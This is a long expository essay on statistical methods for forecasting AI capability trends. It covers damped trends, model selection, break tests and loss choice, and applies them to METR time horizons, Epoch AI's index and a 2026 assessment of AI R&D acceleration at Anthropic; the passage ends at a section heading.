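Holt's method projects a straight line on the ordinary scale, so these tests show that even straight lines tend to overshoot, but they don't directly test damping against constant growth. There is less evidence from methods that use logarithms. After the M4 competition, Castle and colleagues devised a method that takes logarithms in nearly every series and halves the average growth rate. It scored 0.865, but they report no version with the full growth rate for comparison.

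The series also differ from AI trends. Gardner warns that the damped trend may forecast too little growth in strongly trending series. In the 1985 test, a commercial system that damped every trend had very good median errors but poor mean errors, because its forecasts fell far below some series that kept growing. In a subset of 20 yearly series, most with strong trends, fitting the model produced damping in only about a fifth, and the damped method did no better than the undamped one. Damping was more common in the M3 data, which weakens the case for treating such series as an exception. Gardner and McKenzie found it in 84% or 70% of all M3 series, depending on the starting values, and their figures add up to 71% or 57% for yearly series.

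A damped forecast's better accuracy also doesn't prove that growth slowed. Suppose a series always grows by 10 a year, but a noisy estimate puts the trend at 0 or 20 with equal probability. A forecaster who uses the estimate unchanged is always wrong by 10 for each year ahead. One who halves it is wrong by that amount half the time and exactly right otherwise, which halves the mean squared error even though the true trend never changed. When records are short and noisy, damping can therefore reduce forecast error whether or not growth slows.

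### Why a better fit may forecast worse

When there is too little data for a backtest, analysts often compare how well models fit past data. This comparison favors the more complicated model. Constant growth is the damped model with φ fixed at 1. Since 1 is among the permitted values of φ, estimating φ can't make the fit worse, and it improves the fit unless 1 is the best value. A logistic curve has the same advantage over an exponential, because it approaches one as its ceiling rises.

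Information criteria correct for this with a penalty. Let L be the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the observed data. Let k be the number of fitted parameters and n the number of observations. Lower values are better:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

In large samples, adding an ordinary parameter with no real use lowers −2 ln L by 1 on average. Akaike's criterion, AIC, adds a penalty of 2 per parameter to estimate how well the model would predict new data from the same process. Choosing by AIC still keeps a useless parameter about 16% of the time. The Bayesian criterion, BIC, approximates how probable each model is given the data, if both were equally plausible beforehand. Its penalty per parameter is 3.0 with 20 observations and 4.6 with 100, which reduces false acceptances to about 8% and 3%. AIC needs a further correction for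 very short records. With 12 observations, the correction raises the penalty for adding a fourth parameter from 2 to 4.7.

To compute a leave-one-out score, the analyst removes each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability density the model gives to the missing value. But when that value lies in the middle of a time series, the model has been fitted to data from both sides of it. The score then mostly measures how well the model fills gaps, whereas a forecaster has to extend the series beyond its end. A rolling backtest avoids this problem by leaving out everything after the forecast date.

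If one model uses raw values and the other logarithms, their AICs can't be compared directly because their likelihoods refer to different units. The analyst first has to add twice the sum of ln y to the AIC of the logarithmic model. Choosing a model by information criterion also doesn't reliably beat a good default. Gardner cites a study of the M3 data in which using the damped trend for every series compared favourably with complex procedures that used information criteria to pick a model for each series.

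### Testing for a break

Growth may also have switched from one constant rate to another at a breakpoint. If an outside event gives the date, such as a change of law, the economist Gregory Chow's test from 1960 applies. The analyst fits one straight line to the logarithms of the whole series and then separate lines before and after the date:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, and k is the number of coefficients per line, which is 2 here. If 24 observations give an S of 1.2 and an S₁ + S₂ of 0.8, F is (0.4/2)/(0.8/20) = 5.0. Without a break, F would exceed 3.5 only 5% of the time, so the analyst rejects the single line. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and have equal variance on both sides of the break, and a series of successive records may well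 violate that assumption.

The threshold also assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who picks the date by eye has in effect tried many dates and kept the one where the bend looks sharpest. If there were no break and the tests at ten dates were independent, at least one would look significant at the 5% level 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. In standard large-sample tables for a search over the middle 70% of the data, the 5% threshold for two coefficients is a little under 6, compared with 3 for a known date. By that standard, the F of 5.0 is no longer significant. The exact threshold is different for trending data, but it is raised for the same reason.

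Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimise the total squared error. The analyst then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, using thresholds that account for the search over dates. The method also gives a confidence interval for each date. Each segment must have a minimum length, often 15% of the record, so the method can't place a break in the most recent stretch, where forecasters would most like to detect one.

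### How the choice of loss can decide the winner

For the earlier series 10, 20, 40, the constant-growth projection was 80, 160, 320 and the logistic projection was 72, 112, 148. Suppose the next three values are actually 84, 150 and 215.

| Year | Outcome | Squared error, constant growth | Squared error, logistic | Squared log error, constant growth | Squared log error, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
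| 4 | 84 | 16 | 144 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 1,444 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 215 | 11,025 | 4,489 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Total | | 11,141 | 6,077 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The logistic curve is clearly more accurate than constant growth on raw values but clearly less accurate on logarithms. On both scales, constant growth was closer in years 4 and 5 and the logistic curve was closer in year 6, but the scales weight those years differently. In raw values, the misses in year 6 are so large that they outweigh the other two years together. In logarithms, being 10% too high counts the same at 80 as at 320, so constant growth's advantage in years 4 and 5 outweighs the logistic curve's advantage in year 6.

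Forecast errors can reasonably be measured in raw values or in logarithms, depending on the question. Someone buying computer hardware to serve users has reason to use raw values, because the absolute shortfall is what affects them. Someone asking whether the doubling time has changed should use logarithms. For AI capability, the choice of measure can determine which model ranks higher without anyone noticing. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability scores to time horizons, a squared error in index points works like a squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, and scoring the same forecasts in hours could reverse the ranking.

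When results are averaged over many series, the loss used for fitting tends to matter less. Gardner reports that Makridakis and Michèle Hibon re-examined the first competition's series, trying many losses and starting values, and found little difference in average accuracy. They cautioned that this may not hold for individual series, especially those with extreme observations. The caution is relevant to AI progress because a forecaster usually has one short series, whose latest values are also its largest.

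### When the past contains no turning point

A rolling backtest scores models on the changes that actually happened. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for ten years. A constant-growth projection then has less error than any damped one at every starting date and horizon. The analyst might conclude that the trend is very durable.

But a trend with a 90% chance of surviving each year has a 35% chance of surviving ten years. Even with a 74% annual chance, it would survive ten years about one time in twenty. The perfect record therefore can't rule out a φ of 0.9. With that φ, the damped trend projects 58-fold growth over the next ten years, compared with 1,024-fold under constant growth. More frequent measurements don't help much, because 120 monthly values of a smooth curve contain no example of a break. More starting dates don't help much either, because they all test the models on the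 same unbroken decade.

Damped forecasts could score well in the competitions because the competitions pooled thousands of series, many of which changed trend during the test period. For a single series whose trend has not yet changed, evidence about how soon growth might slow has to come from similar series that did slow, or from knowledge of what has been driving the growth and how long that can last.

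## Can early data show that growth is levelling off?

Even in a single unbroken series, ordinary measurement error can hide a slowdown in logistic growth until about half the growth is over, because the early signs are so faint. Epidemiologists ran into this problem in 2020. In February 2026, three researchers claimed to have found early signs of a slowdown in AI time horizons, but the next models exceeded their curve almost immediately.

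### How small the bend is

A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling K grows at r(1 − 0.1), or 0.9r. Its later course is easiest to follow through the odds, y/(K − y), which grow at the constant rate r. At a tenth of the ceiling, the odds are 1 to 9. In the time an exponential with growth rate r takes to double n times, the odds also double n times. They are then 2ⁿ to 9, and the curve has reached 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 9) of its ceiling.

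| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential, multiple of start | Logistic, multiple of start | Exponential ÷ logistic | Logistic's growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.82r |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.69r |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.53r |
| 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 0.36r |

The logistic curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, shortly after the third doubling. The exponential is then 1.8 times as high. This ratio depends very little on where the comparison starts. If the logistic curve starts at a share s of its ceiling, the ratio is 2(1 − s), which is always less than 2.

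Even this overstates what an analyst can see, because the analyst doesn't know the growth rate r and has to estimate it from the same data. The slowdown lowers that estimate, which hides much of the bend. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the starting value and the four logistic values in the table grows by 59% per period (the time in which the original exponential doubles). It comes within 11% of all five values, although the last is well past the inflection point. One period after the last value, the line is 45% too high, and after two it is about twice as high as the curve.

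### What measurement error can hide

METR puts the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for recent systems. A logistic curve at its inflection point is about half the exponential it first followed, so the gap between them is within that error. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, while the two curves in the table differ by a factor of 2.5 after four doublings.

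The intervals are this wide because METR has few long tasks. Its suite contains 228 tasks, but *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the precision of a system's horizon depends most on the tasks it solves about half the time. The frontier horizon moved from about one hour to four hours during 2025, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in that range. When METR tested Opus 4.6, the suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. For long tasks, METR also more often estimates how long a person would need instead of timing attempts.

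Running each system several times on each task helps less than it would if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, with independent runs, a system would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it attempts. The actual figure is 83%, so a second run often gives the same result as the first. Measuring more systems helps more, because an average of several horizons is more precise than a single one. But all the systems attempt the same tasks, so if METR has misjudged the length of a task, the horizons of many systems shift in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shared error.

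### Why nobody could date the epidemic's peak

Perhaps better data would solve the problem. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested that idea on the first COVID-19 wave in Spain. They used a standard epidemic model in which people are susceptible, infected or removed (recovered or dead), and added a fourth group, people in confinement. Susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p. Infections then grow at the rate

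growth rate = β × (share of people outside confinement) − (r + μ)

where β is the infection rate and r + μ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The share outside confinement starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q). The growth rate therefore falls under any lockdown, and the curve of cases bends. But cases peak only if the growth rate falls below zero. Under a weaker lockdown, the bend leads to a second, slower exponential, which continues until the epidemic runs short of people to infect.

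The median fitted values (β = 0.425, r + μ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day) show how close continued growth and eventual decline can be. With these values, cases double every 1.7 days before confinement and every 31 days in the long run, so growth slows enormously but cases don't peak. If p is 0.003 instead, so that slightly fewer people leave confinement each day, the long-run growth rate is negative and cases eventually decline. Yet 18 days into the lockdown, the equations give daily growth rates of 13.2% and 12.4% for the two values of p, and the numbers of infected people differ by only about 6%.

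Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's daily data up to 29 March, 18 days after schools closed. The model matched the past data well, but its 95% interval for the future ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that cases would peak. The forecast assumed that the earlier measures would stay unchanged, but Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak around 18 April doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

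The uncertainty remained even with perfect data. Castro and colleagues generated a complete, noise-free series from the model itself, using parameter values under which the epidemic never comes under control. The fit to the growing phase still left a 3% chance that it would. More days of data did not always narrow the forecast. Even after the peak, their estimate of when confirmed cases would drop below 1,000 spanned about three months. The journal version is titled *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*.

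Other outbreaks suggest how soon a turning point can be detected after it occurs. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* looks back at the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto using a generalised logistic curve. The outbreak's three turning points became detectable 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. The last was on 24 May, and the estimated final number of cases was 223 with data to 25 May and 271 four days later, before settling near 249 by 6 June. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of Brazil's 2015–16 Zika outbreak also converged only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Information from outside the case data could make the estimates converge sooner. Mosquito numbers in Brazil drop from May each year, so the turning point was probably before May, and fixing it at a date close to the true one improved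 the estimate of the final size.

Levelling off is harder to detect early in AI capability than in an epidemic, because frontier AI systems arrive only a few times a year, while new cases are reported daily. Epidemiologists also understand how infection spreads, but nobody knows what would slow AI progress the way the end of the mosquito season slows a mosquito-borne disease.

### The claim that AI passed its inflection point in 2025

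Despite these difficulties, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data already show growth levelling off. The researchers first released the argument in February 2026, and it later became a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. METR had reported that S-curves fitted to its data put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models and dated the inflection point to June 2025.

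METR's trend minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues' sigmoid minimises squared errors in the horizon itself. They compared the two curves on the second measure, which favours the sigmoid because it was fitted to that measure. Measuring errors this way also gives the latest few models nearly all the influence. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so a curve that put it at zero would add 16 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, while a 10% miss on Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, would add more than 800. The sigmoid's inflection point therefore depends mostly on a handful of recent estimates, which have the widest error bars.

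They also built a more elaborate model, which treats AI capability as the product of two components, each following its own S-curve. One is the capability of the base model, which comes from training on large amounts of data. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The estimated inflection point for base capability was 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and the one for reasoning was 6 June 2026. On this account, improvement in base models was already slowing when reasoning took over as the source of growth, and improvement in reasoning would soon slow as well.

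A theorem in the paper covers the general case, in which capability is the product of k S-curves whose midpoints lie a distance α apart. The growth rate of the product is the sum of the curves' growth rates. If every curve starts with a growth rate of 1, the product starts with a growth rate of k, which falls by about 1 each time another curve flattens. With four curves, the growth rate goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. After j curves have flattened, the logarithm of capability is roughly −(α/2)(k − j)², a downward-bending parabola in j.

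The result holds for a fixed number of parts, so it can't show that AI progress will level off. Another part of the same kind would add its own growth rate to the total, and capability could keep growing exponentially for as long as enough new parts arrived. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a built-in plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that whether to expect one can only be judged from knowledge of the field.

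They acknowledge several other weaknesses. They scored all their curves on the data used to fit them, and their models have more parameters than METR's. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the competing methods minimise different losses. They had no direct evidence that the components multiply rather than combine in some other way. The model also leaves out the growth in data and model size that drove much of the progress before GPT-4. They say they aimed to show that a plateau is a plausible alternative to exponential growth, but the conference paper's title makes a much stronger claim.

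### What the next models did to the curve

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper appeared. METR's result for one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was evidence against the sigmoid. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes the releases themselves as "effectively debunking the paper in real time", but the releases alone couldn't do that, because a new model has no measured time horizon until someone runs it on the tasks.

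A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. If that point was in June 2025, the curve must have been at 6 hours or more then to reach Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours. The best estimate for OpenAI's o3, released that April, was about 110 minutes. Even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, requires about 2 hours 40 minutes at the inflection point. A June 2025 inflection point therefore doesn't fit the data even with the wide error bars, at least if the curve was close to the horizons METR had measured at the time.

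On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the paper first in a mock hall of fame for curves wrongly identified as sigmoids, and marked the next model's result far off the curve. He accepts that exponential growth must end eventually, but objects that analysts keep placing the end at the time they are writing. He wants anyone who forecasts a plateau to provide a model of what drives AI progress, such as the growth of data centres and the pace of algorithmic improvement. He thinks someone without such a model should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

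His criticism of the sigmoid is fair, but he doesn't discuss the two-part model, which failed less clearly. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then level off, so Opus 4.6 came too early to distinguish the two. Before they were due to separate, METR's measurements had already become unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian describe Claude Mythos, added in May 2026, as the last system on the chart. Time horizons therefore can't test the two-part forecast well, and evidence for or against it has to come from other measures.

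Ge and colleagues have not withdrawn the claim about the simple sigmoid. In the abstract of their *Position* paper, they still put its inflection point in the past, and they also call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them. One rigorous way would be to record a dated forecast before each new release, and the sigmoid would have failed that test quickly. Without such a record, an analyst can refit the curve after every surprise, with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, and never count the earlier miss.

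The weaker claim, that METR's data can't exclude a plateau, still holds. A new record above one S-curve rules out that curve and others with similarly low ceilings, but it is very little evidence against a curve whose ceiling is ten times higher. Other curves may pass a test against later data, but that doesn't exclude a plateau if the test included no curve with a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves by their errors on later data, and none of them has a ceiling. The slowest is a straight line in the index or in the logarithm of the time horizon.

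### Four trends with nearly the same past

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did include a curve with a ceiling. He reanalysed METR's task results with a method from educational testing, which gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time but also varies at random, because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others. He then let ability follow one of four trends over time:

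- A linear trend, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.
- A quadratic trend, which makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially.
- A power law, which can bend either way.
- A saturating trend, in which ability follows an S-curve to a ceiling.

The four trends' leave-one-out scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie, and their errors in predicting success were nearly identical. This is weaker evidence than a backtest would give, but it means that past data give little help in choosing among the trends, which lead to very different futures. Moss calculated when each trend would reach a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years. He connects the 125-year horizon with the AI Futures group's forecast of a fully automated coder.

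| Trend in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three trends give dates that differ by 10 months for the nearer threshold and by 31 months for the further one. The saturating trend almost never reaches either. Each interval assumes its trend is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which trend is right. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow even if the trend is correct, because he treated METR's figures for how long tasks take humans as exact.

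When Moss fitted a power law, the data favoured the version that bends upwards over the one that bends downwards. That can count against a power-law slowdown, which would already show some slowing in past data. It isn't evidence against a saturating curve, which can run almost straight through all the available data and bend only afterwards. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, but his estimate of that date barely moved from the range he had assumed before looking at the data.

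Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, replied that Moss had left out METR's older data, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the linear trend and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss refitted all four trends to the combined data, their scores differed by only about 3 points. Including the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well, but it didn't distinguish the saturating trend from the others.

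The longer exchange was about reliability. Moss had claimed that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long because METR ignored the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. A system may solve a task of average difficulty 80% of the time and still succeed much less often on a randomly chosen one, because hard tasks lower its success rate more than easy ones raise it. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the variation in difficulty already affects the curve's shape. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed METR's method, but he still doubted that it measured success on a random task.

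Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model. He agreed with Moss's definition, but his 80% horizons were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's model mistook errors in the human times for real differences in difficulty. He noted that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had timed human attempts. He had also heard that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a timed attempt, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. For what Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 42 minutes by METR's method, 110 minutes by Moss's calculation for a task of average difficulty, and 5 minutes by his calculation for a random task.

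These disagreements affect the forecast dates less than their size suggests. In Moss's tables, switching from a task of average difficulty to a random one delays the one-month threshold by 11 months under the quadratic trend and by 20 months under the linear one. Whether the threshold is reached at all depends on whether the chosen trend saturates.

### A bend can also come from the tasks

Even a clear bend in time horizons would not necessarily mean that AI was improving more slowly. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, calls the shallow straight line of Epoch AI's index and the steep curve of time horizons essentially the same picture. Where an inflection point falls depends on which measure an analyst uses. Under Ho and colleagues' exponential conversion, if capability followed an S-curve, the horizon in hours would reach its inflection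 point later than the index score did, so for a while only the score would have passed it.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows that METR's scale is itself also uneven, because difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. To test this by cross-validation, they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted their models to four and predicted success on the fifth. Both models had lower average errors than METR's straight-line assumption on all 12 measures, although the evidence was inconclusive for most individual systems.

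The correction mainly affects older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moves some of their estimates outside METR's published 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the observed exponential growth, and one of their results supports a version of it. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). Ability on their scale has therefore risen about as steadily as METR's chart suggests, even though the uneven part of the scale distorts individual horizons.

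The unevenness would matter more if METR extended the suite beyond its present limit of about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising at the same pace with the logarithm of human time. If it rose faster over some range of task lengths, the chart would seem to level off even if AI kept improving at a constant rate. A straight-line model of difficulty can't reveal this change, so they recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, alongside the horizons.

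## How is an acceleration told from noise?

Measurement error can make steady growth look like an acceleration, just as it can hide a slowdown. A new set of tasks can also create a false acceleration, as can a start date that an analyst picks because the line looks steepest from there. Even so, the evidence that AI progress sped up around 2024 is fairly strong. The evidence for a second acceleration, since late 2025, comes mostly from one company, Anthropic, which has kept much of it secret.

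### One table, three doubling times

In January 2026 METR recalculated its time horizons on a larger set of tasks and gave doubling times for three periods, all ending with the same recent models. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table below projects the horizon two years ahead at each rate, starting from 5 hours, which is roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

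| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 66 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 238 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,470 hours |

The shortest of these horizons is less than two weeks of full-time work and the longest is almost nine months.

Random error in the horizons probably can't explain the whole difference between the doubling times. Two years contain 8.2 doublings at 89 days each, 5.6 at 131 days and 3.7 at 196 days. If the true doubling time were 131 days, METR could get 89 days over a two-year window only by misjudging the ratio of the last horizon to the first by a factor of six. If it were 196 days, the error would have to be a factor of 22. METR's usual error for one model is about a factor of two, and its trends use many models. Chance might therefore account for part of the gap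 between 131 and 89 days, but hardly for the gap between 196 and 89.

The acceleration could also come from the uneven part of METR's scale, between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons should grow unusually fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded horizons that allow a rough check: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 and o1, yet the horizon doubled only about every 190 days. From o1 to Opus 4.6 it doubled about every 102 days. The uneven scale therefore can't have caused the acceleration, and it may have hidden some of it.

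The last few months of the record are much harder to interpret. The table shows the range of doubling times implied by the wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon, assuming the earlier model's horizon is exact.

| Measured from | Opus 4.6 at 5.3 hours | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | Opus 4.6 at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 14 months earlier | 143 days | 102 days | 64 days |
| GPT-5, 6 months earlier | 222 days | 91 days | 41 days |

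Even the lowest value in the interval implies faster growth over 14 months than the trend since 2019, but over six months the interval is compatible with both a sharp acceleration and a return to the old pace. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

### Too few hard tasks

Opus 4.6 failed too few of METR's tasks for a precise estimate of its time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that, of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR could rule out a short horizon with some confidence but had little evidence against a very long one, so the upper end of the interval is very high.

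When a model fails so few tasks, its horizon estimate also depends more on the statistical method. The fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated the horizons of recent models, and the correction lowered some by up to 20%. In one of METR's *Notes* that month, Alexander Barry examined how other modelling choices affect the estimates.

A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the end of a two-year window, it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to 93, so the correction is no reason to doubt the faster trend since 2024. At the end of a six-month window, it would lengthen the doubling time to about 106 days, so small technical changes can matter a good deal to claims about the latest half-year.

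### Epoch AI's breakpoint in April 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a check that doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. It rose about 15 points a year in the later period, which implies about 8 points a year in the earlier one.

The date of the acceleration comes from a piecewise fit, which joins two lines at the breakpoint where they best match the scores. Adding parameters can't worsen a fit to the same data, so Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves on later data is a better test of the bend. A gradually steepening curve is an obvious alternative to a sharp bend, and the two look almost the same near the breakpoint.

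The date of the breakpoint is quite uncertain. With slopes of 8 and 15, moving the breakpoint by three months shifts the fitted line by less than two points, and only a few models set new records in any three months. Requiring the lines to meet can also put the breakpoint too early. If scores had jumped when o1-preview came out in September 2024, two joined lines could fit the jump best by starting the steeper line some months before it. A breakpoint in April is therefore weak evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration.

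Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Models take that test without external tools, and developers have not recently focused their training on that kind of work. The result on WeirdML V2 is weak evidence against an acceleration, because the benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models directly on such problems, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

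A later estimate from Epoch AI, with data to 1 September 2026, puts the slope at 14 points a year since September 2024. The difference from 15 is too small to show a slowdown, especially because the start dates differ. There doesn't seem to have been a second acceleration either, at least among the models Epoch AI has been able to score.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The main evidence for a second acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of how much code employees produced. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

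The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A year at the new rate would bring as much progress as about 23 months at the old one, or between 18 and 34 months across the interval.

Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for doubts about what the index measures and how to read the internal evidence. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader and vaguer work.

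The estimate is a ratio, so an unusually slow baseline would inflate it. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal pace was a quarter higher than its pace in the baseline period, the recent pace would be only 1.5 times normal. Ramez Naam also objects, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without speeding up the frontier, which would be consistent with Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year.

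The index could also understate growth. METR notes that some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and that the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

The exact multiple matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

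### A bend or a step?

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a much stronger model than its predecessors. With only the public models, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue that scores took a single step up at Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

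A single jump in scores and a lasting change in their growth rate can look the same at first. AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate, which was therefore about 15. The table compares that change in slope with a single jump of 7 points, a size chosen for illustration.

| Months after October 2025 | Points above old trend, change of slope | Points above old trend, one jump |
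|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 12 | 14 | 7 |

The two explanations predict the same result at six months, so only later models can distinguish them. METR had access to three that the public did not. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4 and reports that they finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, a single step at Mythos no longer explains the data once those models are included.

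A jump combined with a smaller increase in slope still fits the scores. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, raised the figure to 1.69. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's 1.9, because dprkay's baseline runs up to Mythos and includes the months after October 2025. But they suggest that part of what METR measured as a steeper slope may have been a single advance.

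The slope also depends on which models are included. Without the Mythos family, dprkay gets 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for Mythos models alone. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of those rates can't last. Anthropic's smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's output. Some of the data points may not be independent. Two internal versions share their dates with public models, and dprkay takes this to mean that they came from the same initial training. Their scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently doubled it, but thinks the bend could be noise.

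METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get the acceleration by scaling up training compute faster than before. But compute could still have produced a one-time jump if Mythos was on the long-run compute trend and some of the smaller models around it were well below it. Mythos would then stand out even though compute growth had never sped up. dprkay raises this possibility, and the public version of METR's assessment doesn't include the compute data needed to settle it.

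METR's update of 20 November can't settle whether the pace at Anthropic has recently changed either, because it covers only public models and the case for a change relies on other models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure, which supports a rapid pace in general.

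### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

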